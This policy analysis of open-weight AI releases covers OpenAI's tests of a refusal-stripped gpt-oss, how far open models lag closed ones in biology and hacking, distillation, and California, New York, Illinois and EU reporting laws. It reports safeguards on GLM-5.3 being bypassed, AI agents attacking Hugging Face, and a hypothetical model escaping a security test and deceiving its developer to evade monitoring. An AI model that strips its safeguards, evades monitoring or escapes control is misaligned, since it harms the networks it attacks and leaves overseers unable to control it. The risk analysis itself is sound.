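Wallace and colleagues first removed the refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained one version, which had access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and also compared the biology version with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

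| Test | What it measured | How the modified gpt-oss did |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical biology know-how that is hard to find in print | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3, about level with all three open models |
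| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished instructions | Below o3, clearly above the open models |
| Professional hacking challenges | Solving difficult security puzzles | Below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Chaining steps into an attack on a simulated network | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

Zhang reports a 1.2-point gap in o3's favour, but probably for a different version of gpt-oss. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing.

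Wallace and colleagues say that two findings contributed to the decision to release, along with other considerations such as safeguards and possible attackers. First, the modified model was, on the whole, no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Second, the release would add little to what people could already do with other open models.

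I think this was a serious attempt, and much more informative than counting refusals. But the result is an estimate of what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025, and the weights will remain available to attackers with better methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. They also didn't try adding the filtered biology documents back. The machine learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

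Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework and without external oversight. SecureBio helped with the testing, but OpenAI alone decided what result would be good enough. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

### Marginal risk

The second part of OpenAI's case relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available:

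marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. A developer that considers only its own model's capabilities would miss this.

The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its own model, gpt-oss, to be harmful but tested rival open models without doing the same. It therefore underestimated what attackers could already do, and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This error made OpenAI more cautious, but a developer could just as easily pick a baseline that makes its release look harmless. A closed model is a particularly doubtful baseline, since its host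 can block a user or fix a weakness later.

The bigger problem is that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose a model that scores 70 on some test would give an attacker serious help, and the best open model scores 50. A developer publishes one that scores 54, reasoning that four more points add little. The next developer uses 54 as the baseline and publishes a model that scores 58. After five such releases the best open model scores 70, though each developer could truthfully say it had added little. A careless release makes this worse by raising the baseline for everyone who tests carefully afterwards.

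Wallace and colleagues warn about this, and recommend considering absolute risk as well. In the example, that would mean refusing to publish anything near 70, however small the step. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to periodically review whether a series of releases has changed what is acceptable. But if one company stops at an absolute limit and another doesn't, the first gives up the benefits of its release and a dangerous model is available anyway.

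### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering and modular training work best when a danger depends on precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for biology, while other teams had poor results when they filtered out toxic text. A model doesn't need rare facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. It presumably doesn't need them to write a fraudulent email either, so these methods would do little against scams or propaganda.

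Specialised virology is close to the ideal case for filtering. It makes up a small share of the training data, and most people who use a model for programming or office work would never notice it was missing. Prevention is also especially valuable in biology because vaccines take so long to develop. Even here, filtering isn't certain to work. Casper and colleagues cite research in which it failed for some niche science topics, and they ask whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

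Hacking is much harder to separate from what people want a model to do. Network defenders have to find the same flaws as attackers, and both need a model that understands software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are so closely linked. The modular experiment doesn't settle the question, because its cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers, while most of the code went into the shared core. Deleting that module might remove knowledge of the research literature but leave much of the practical skill.

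OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. Training gpt-oss on hacking challenges barely improved its performance on them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, using tools badly and giving up too early on promising ideas. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses in all their models because they also hinder ordinary software work. As they succeed, their models will probably become better at hacking even without specific training. Less than a year after those tests, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

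A model stripped of everything useful to a hacker would be poor at programming, and few people would want to download it. For cyber skills, it is more practical to decide when to publish the weights and how much time to give defenders to find and fix flaws first.

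## How much time do limits on open release buy?

Keeping a model's weights closed delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. In 2026, open-weight models have matched closed ones after about four months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. After that, anyone who can run the open model has much the same ability. The delay is long enough to fix a lot of software but much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

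### How abilities spread from closed models

The fastest route is theft, because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once. The size of the file gives the developer some protection. If a company limited the traffic leaving its servers to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 13 days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3 over the network, and the company might notice in that time. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who could carry the file out on a disk. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so only that state would gain the model, and no public measurement would detect the theft.

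A rival can also use distillation, which requires only the closed model's answers, not its weights. The developer can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, but it can't stop giving answers, because it sells them. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American laboratories want Congress to relax competition law so they can work together against theft and distillation.

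The last route is to train a comparable model independently. Within two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models that scored within 1.4 points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. All three companies kept their weights closed. But once several companies have an ability, any one of them, or the next company to catch up, could spread it by publishing its model's weights.

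### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI used this index to measure the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

This comparison was generous to the open models. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

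The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. That would raise Epoch AI's average lag to nearly eight months. However, private testers often use outside hosts, which may run the open models badly and exaggerate the gap. Nathan Lambert also objects in Interconnects, his newsletter on AI models, that the standard tests use simple set-ups, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding software.

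The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results from two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.
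- **A simulated attack.** The models had to break into a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it.

AISI regards the simulation as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result on hacking. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6, but that its overall abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

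It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's overall estimate has risen from the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities has fallen from the 6–10 months it found for most of 2025. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how quickly open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026.

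Once open models catch up, they can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for either Claude model.

### Kimi K3 and later models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. By that measure, K3 was 95 days behind. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on RedMonk's research, K3 cost about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar ability on one widely used index. On another index, which focuses on practical work, K3 ranked only tenth.

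K3 was much further behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

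The institutes also tested K3 on the 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten could be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. On a real network, though, failed attempts might set off alarms, and the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm.

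The next strong Chinese release followed within weeks. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later used simple techniques to get round the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

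Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview, which the company had announced about five months earlier, have "now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so an outside estimate is useful. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's measurement for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 a little further behind the closed frontier than Anthropic's account might suggest.

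Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest recent lag. According to Raschka, it was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waits between releases, so it tends to be longer than a lag measured on release day. Raschka's figures start from a closed model's public release, but the laboratory may have had the same ability privately before then.

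The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, was already available. A rule that stopped only American companies from publishing weights would therefore not have delayed access to Ergo's level of general ability, though it might have delayed access to some specialised skill in which Ergo was ahead.

The gap between open models and the frontier can also give false comfort. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. An open model can likewise become good enough for a particular kind of attack while better closed models keep pulling ahead.

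### How much does distillation explain?

If Chinese developers have kept up mainly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, closed developers could lengthen the lag by guarding those outputs better. This would make little difference if Chinese developers have kept up through their own research.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of harvesting Claude's answers. @IT reports that the White House stepped up its own accusations of illicit distillation and floated the ban on Chinese models less than a week after K3's release. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this as unproven. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5, so any copying from GPT-5.5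 must have happened late in GLM-5.2's development.

If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 2,000 tokens, they would total roughly 32 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small biology models on 550 billion. The exchanges therefore couldn't have supplied most of a large model's general knowledge, but they would be plenty for the later stage of training, in which a model learns to write better code or work through long tasks.

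Lambert doubts that distillation is the main explanation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest assumption is that Z.ai is very good at its work, and points out that few companies have worked on one line of models for longer. Z.ai released its first GLM model in March 2021 and a much larger one in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Dean Ball, whose employer OpenAI is one of the alleged victims, also doubts that distillation explains the Chinese results. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

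K3's weakness in hacking is consistent with either view. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

A better test is under way, because American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which estimates that the lag could grow to nine months. If it does, the cause will be hard to identify, because the US has also tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to rented chips. K3.1 Pro's short lag in November doesn't show that the new defences are failing, because Moonshot probably did much of the training before they took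 effect.

### Falling training costs

Independent training gets easier every year as researchers find better methods and better data. If the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor *f* each year, then:

computing needed after *t* years = computing needed at the start ÷ *f*ᵗ

The table applies this to an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations to train. The costs assume that one H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

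| Years later | Operations if *f* = 3 | Chip rental | Operations if *f* = 6 | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $210 million | 10²⁶ | $210 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $69 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $23 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $5.8 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $7.7 million | 4.6 × 10²³ | $1 million |

These amounts cover only the final training run. A developer also has to pay for researchers, data preparation and failed experiments. Still, hundreds of organisations might be able to afford an ability two or three years after only a handful of companies could.

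Nobody knows *f* precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That gives an *f* of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At these rates, the computing needed would fall over two years to between a third and a twenty-eighth of the original amount.

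Comparing individual models shows why the estimates vary so much. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 than GPT-4 had in March 2023, with less than a sixth of the computing. That implies an *f* of at least 2.8. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok's release, apparently with about one eighty-sixth of the computing. Treating that as a trend would put *f* in the thousands, which is absurd. More likely, xAI used its computing inefficiently, Moonshot gained something from other companies' models, or the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is wrong.

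Models of a given ability also need less hardware to run over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. A rule against openly releasing today's largest models would therefore have to cover more developers and much smaller models each year to keep limiting access to the same level of ability.

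### Using the time for defence

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that these falling costs mean governments can't hold back a dangerous ability indefinitely without increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. They do get an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with an ability and that ability becoming widely available. In her view, this time is valuable only if people use it to prepare, because otherwise the same attacks just happen later.

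Anthropic tried to use the buffer this way by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits better techniques for directing AI models, so early access doesn't explain the whole increase. Even so, this is good evidence that a few months' head start can help a company with the staff to act on it.

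A fix protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. This used to take rare expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. Open models can now do this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but a model may be able to build an attack from the changed code alone.

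Four to seven months is therefore plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, if its maker sends out fixes soon after publishing them. It may be enough for a company that tests each update before installing it. It is too short for hospitals that would first have to replace old equipment. Defenders also need a closed model that will help them while it is still ahead of open models, as Hugging Face found in July.

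Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than a four-month lag would allow. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later, in December, which was exceptionally fast. It took about another year for roughly half of the world's population to receive a full initial course. It also isn't clear that the lag in biology is four months, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

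An early warning about a biological ability is also less specific than a warning about a software flaw. Mozilla can fix a bug as soon as a model finds it, but vaccine developers wouldn't know which pathogen an attacker might choose. The warning would still allow time for more general preparations, such as stockpiling masks or checking that DNA synthesis companies screen their customers and orders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That is shorter than the measured lag, but in a deliberate attack the 100 days might not start until after people had fallen ill.

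## What must the largest developers account for, and to whom?

Defenders can use a head start only if somebody tells them what to prepare for. As of December 2026, the two main laws requiring the largest AI developers to report severe risks to outsiders are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The state laws mostly require a company to write, publish and follow its own safety rules and to report certain incidents. Many dangerous discoveries don't count as incidents, so a company can know about one for months before anyone outside does.

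### From the test team to the public

Suppose that on 1 December a test team at a large Californian developer finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company's engineers already use the model for programming. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has never left the company's servers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which abilities it treats as dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert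 help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The hacking ability could qualify, but the company sets the threshold. It must follow its framework and, within 30 days of any significant change, publish the new version with a justification. The framework is public, but the company wrote it before the finding, so readers can learn how the company plans to handle such a discovery but not that it has made one.

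California's Office of Emergency Services is probably the first outside body to learn of the December finding. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. On the three-month schedule, the Office might not learn of the finding until the end of February. The summary is confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

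By the time a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. People who defend networks might first read about a model's cyber abilities on the day customers start using it. Anthropic chose to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, which SB 53 would not have required. A developer can remove details from what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require a developer to publish assessments of a model it never releases.

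### Four laws compared

The three state laws share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the other two. The EU sets a lower threshold and gives its regulator more ways to question a company.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
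| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Nearly the same | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each release; send the state summaries of internal risks | The same, plus register with the state and name major owners | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement and fees | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report to the EU's AI Office |
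| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required, but the company must disclose how far evaluators took part | The same as California | Annual independent audit | The Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
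| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

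California's and New York's regulators differ more than the duties the two states impose. California's Office must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand further documents. New York is setting up a specialist office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the large developers pay for this office, and it can write rules that require more reporting. The office must also approve any change to the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries, whereas in California the company only has to tell the state its schedule.

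The EU's AI Office can request documents and run its own evaluation of a model. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, or after they know it will. The Commission then knows that a powerful model exists or is coming, but not what the test team has found. Signatories to the Code also send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model, normally by the time they put it on the EU market. The Act may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

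### When a finding becomes an incident

An ability that shows up in a test isn't a reportable incident in California, however dangerous it is. SB 53 limits the term "critical safety incident" to four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
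- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Suppose that in January the model escapes from a security test and breaks into another company's servers, causing $5 million of damage. Because nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the break-in unless the model had also deceived it. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty, because a real attack on another company doesn't by itself meet the definition.

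The rule on stolen weights leaves an even larger gap in efforts to limit proliferation. If a foreign government copied a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless somebody died or was injured. Yet other companies and governments need to be warned before the thief uses the model. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of the changes that narrowed the bill was to count some types of incident only if they cause actual harm. New York's law has a shorter deadline but copies California's four definitions, so it has the same gap.

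The EU Code, by contrast, lists the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories should report within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment. A company that operates in both the EU and California might therefore have to report a theft to EU regulators but not to California's.

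California and New York start the reporting deadline for a qualifying event at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone the report by leaving its investigation unfinished. In Illinois, developers report to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

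The public learns about incidents much later and in less detail. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later. These summaries may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will be too late and too general to help a company fix a particular weakness. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed report on how a model got past its controls could help an attacker. Officials can share a report with other parts of government sooner.

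### Employees who report a danger

A member of the test team could alert the authorities much sooner than any scheduled report would. On 2 December, the day after the finding, she could contact California's attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 bars the company from punishing her for this if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The finding alone may not be enough if the company has isolated the model and is following its framework, because she might struggle to show that its activities are dangerous. She would have a stronger case if managers had ignored the result and given hundreds of engineers access.

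She can also report through an anonymous channel inside the company, which large developers must provide. The company must update her on its investigation each month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If she accuses one of them, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person.

If the company dismisses her and she sues, she needs to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because employers hold most of the records. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues.

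These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while using the model for ordinary programming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but some dangers don't involve one. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill, although outside testers may be among the first to find a problem. SB 53's protections also don't cover telling a journalist.

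The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general law, which covers substantial dangers to public safety as well as violations and protects many individual contractors. Illinois added its own whistleblower duties, which require internal reporting channels and forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

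### Auditors and embedded evaluators

All the channels so far depend on the company or its employees. An outside auditor could check whether the company's account is true. Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to undergo such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor's report must say whether the company complied (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also covers what access the auditor gets and what the company must publish about the results. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the framework duties begin in the same later phase as the audits.

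In the example, the auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported the result to the right managers and applied the safeguards in its framework. This would make it harder for the company to quietly ignore the finding. But a company with a weak framework could still pass, because the auditor checks compliance and doesn't certify that the model is safe. A yearly audit is also poorly timed for urgent dangers, since the auditor may not learn of the hacking ability until long after the company has released the model.

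California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to set safety requirements and certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence could attract companies that would otherwise avoid outside scrutiny, but the certifying bodies might compete for customers by setting weaker requirements. An injured person could also lose a claim because a private assessor had made a mistake.

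AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state, set rules on their independence and let people report misconduct. That could make a law like Illinois's more effective, since a company that can pick any auditor has an incentive to pick an undemanding one. Neither bill, in those versions, would require a frontier developer to give an assessor access. SB 813 relies on developers to volunteer, and AB 1405 relies on some other law or contract to require the audit.

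In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could in principle see the December finding within days and question the test team while the company was still deciding what to do. This would be a major improvement on an annual audit, particularly for models that staff use long before release.

How much the pledges achieve depends on their terms. To hold a company to account, an evaluator needs to see unreleased models and failed tests, and must be free to warn a regulator without the company's approval. Without that freedom, even an evaluator who sees everything can only advise the company. The pledges are voluntary, so the companies control when the evaluators start and how much they see. The announcements don't show that anyone has begun work. The EU Code also calls for independent evaluators, but a developer can skip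 them if it shows that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find anyone suitable.

### Developers that publish weights

None of the four laws exempts a frontier model just because its weights are public. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits a weight release. A covered company that publishes weights must therefore publish the same risk summary as one that sells access. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for releasing its latest open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A large developer that did this with a model above the threshold would now break California law.

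The threshold may exclude some of the strongest open models. A common estimate of the computing needed for the main stage of training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so K3 may well be below the threshold. This estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, which can be extensive and counts under the state laws, so K3 could still be above it. But a model can come within a few months of the frontier without meeting the legal definition of a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must review that definition every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

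The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and K3 would reach it with about 16 trillion tokens. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

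This relief does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer of such a model has to test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A developer based outside the EU also needs a representative there whom regulators can contact. K3 would probably not qualify for the relief even without this exclusion, because its licence requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, licences with that kind of commercial restriction don't count as open source.

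Some duties are poorly suited to open models. For example, a developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and one that has published its model's weights may learn of an attack from the news. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, which could fill part of the gap, but the agencies don't have to review those reports. The EU Code acknowledges the problem and, according to Özcan and colleagues, encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models.

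### Who answers for a modified model?

Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards usually doesn't take on the original developer's duties. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, computing power above a set threshold to train a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* likewise refers to a person who trains a frontier model with computing power above the threshold. A criminal who fine-tunes a published model for a few hundred dollars uses far less, so these laws don't require him to publish a framework or report incidents, though he may be breaking other laws.

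The EU has a more explicit rule. According to the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines use the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, a modifier would then count as a new provider if it used more than a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The new provider's duties cover only what it changed. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

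Very few people would meet this threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in their heaviest attacks on small models. By the formula above, training K3 on that much text would take roughly 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 18,000 times less than the EU's threshold. The rule works for a company that spends heavily to build a new product from an open model. It also spares thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for large ones, but it misses a change that takes little compute and makes a model much more dangerous.

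A rule based on the effect of a change would catch more of these cases. It could, for example, impose duties on anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a model above a certain level of ability. But regulators would have to find people who may be anonymous, and the rule could also catch security researchers who remove safeguards for legitimate reasons.

### Suing the developer

Suppose the company releases its model, and an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital can't sue the company under the RAISE Act, which creates no right for private parties to sue over violations. Illinois's law doesn't either, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53. All of this leaves ordinary injury law in place. To win a negligence case in a US court, the hospital would generally have to prove four things:

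1. The developer owed it a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The developer failed to take that care.
3. The failure caused the harm.
4. The law allows compensation for that kind of loss.

The published framework could help with the second point, because the hospital's lawyers could compare what the company promised with what it did. They could also ask a court to order the company to hand over its internal records, including the test results from 1 December. Those records could reveal more than any public report, but probably years after the finding, and a judge might keep them secret. The fourth point can be difficult too, since American courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases. A patient who was injured during the shutdown might have a better claim than the hospital.

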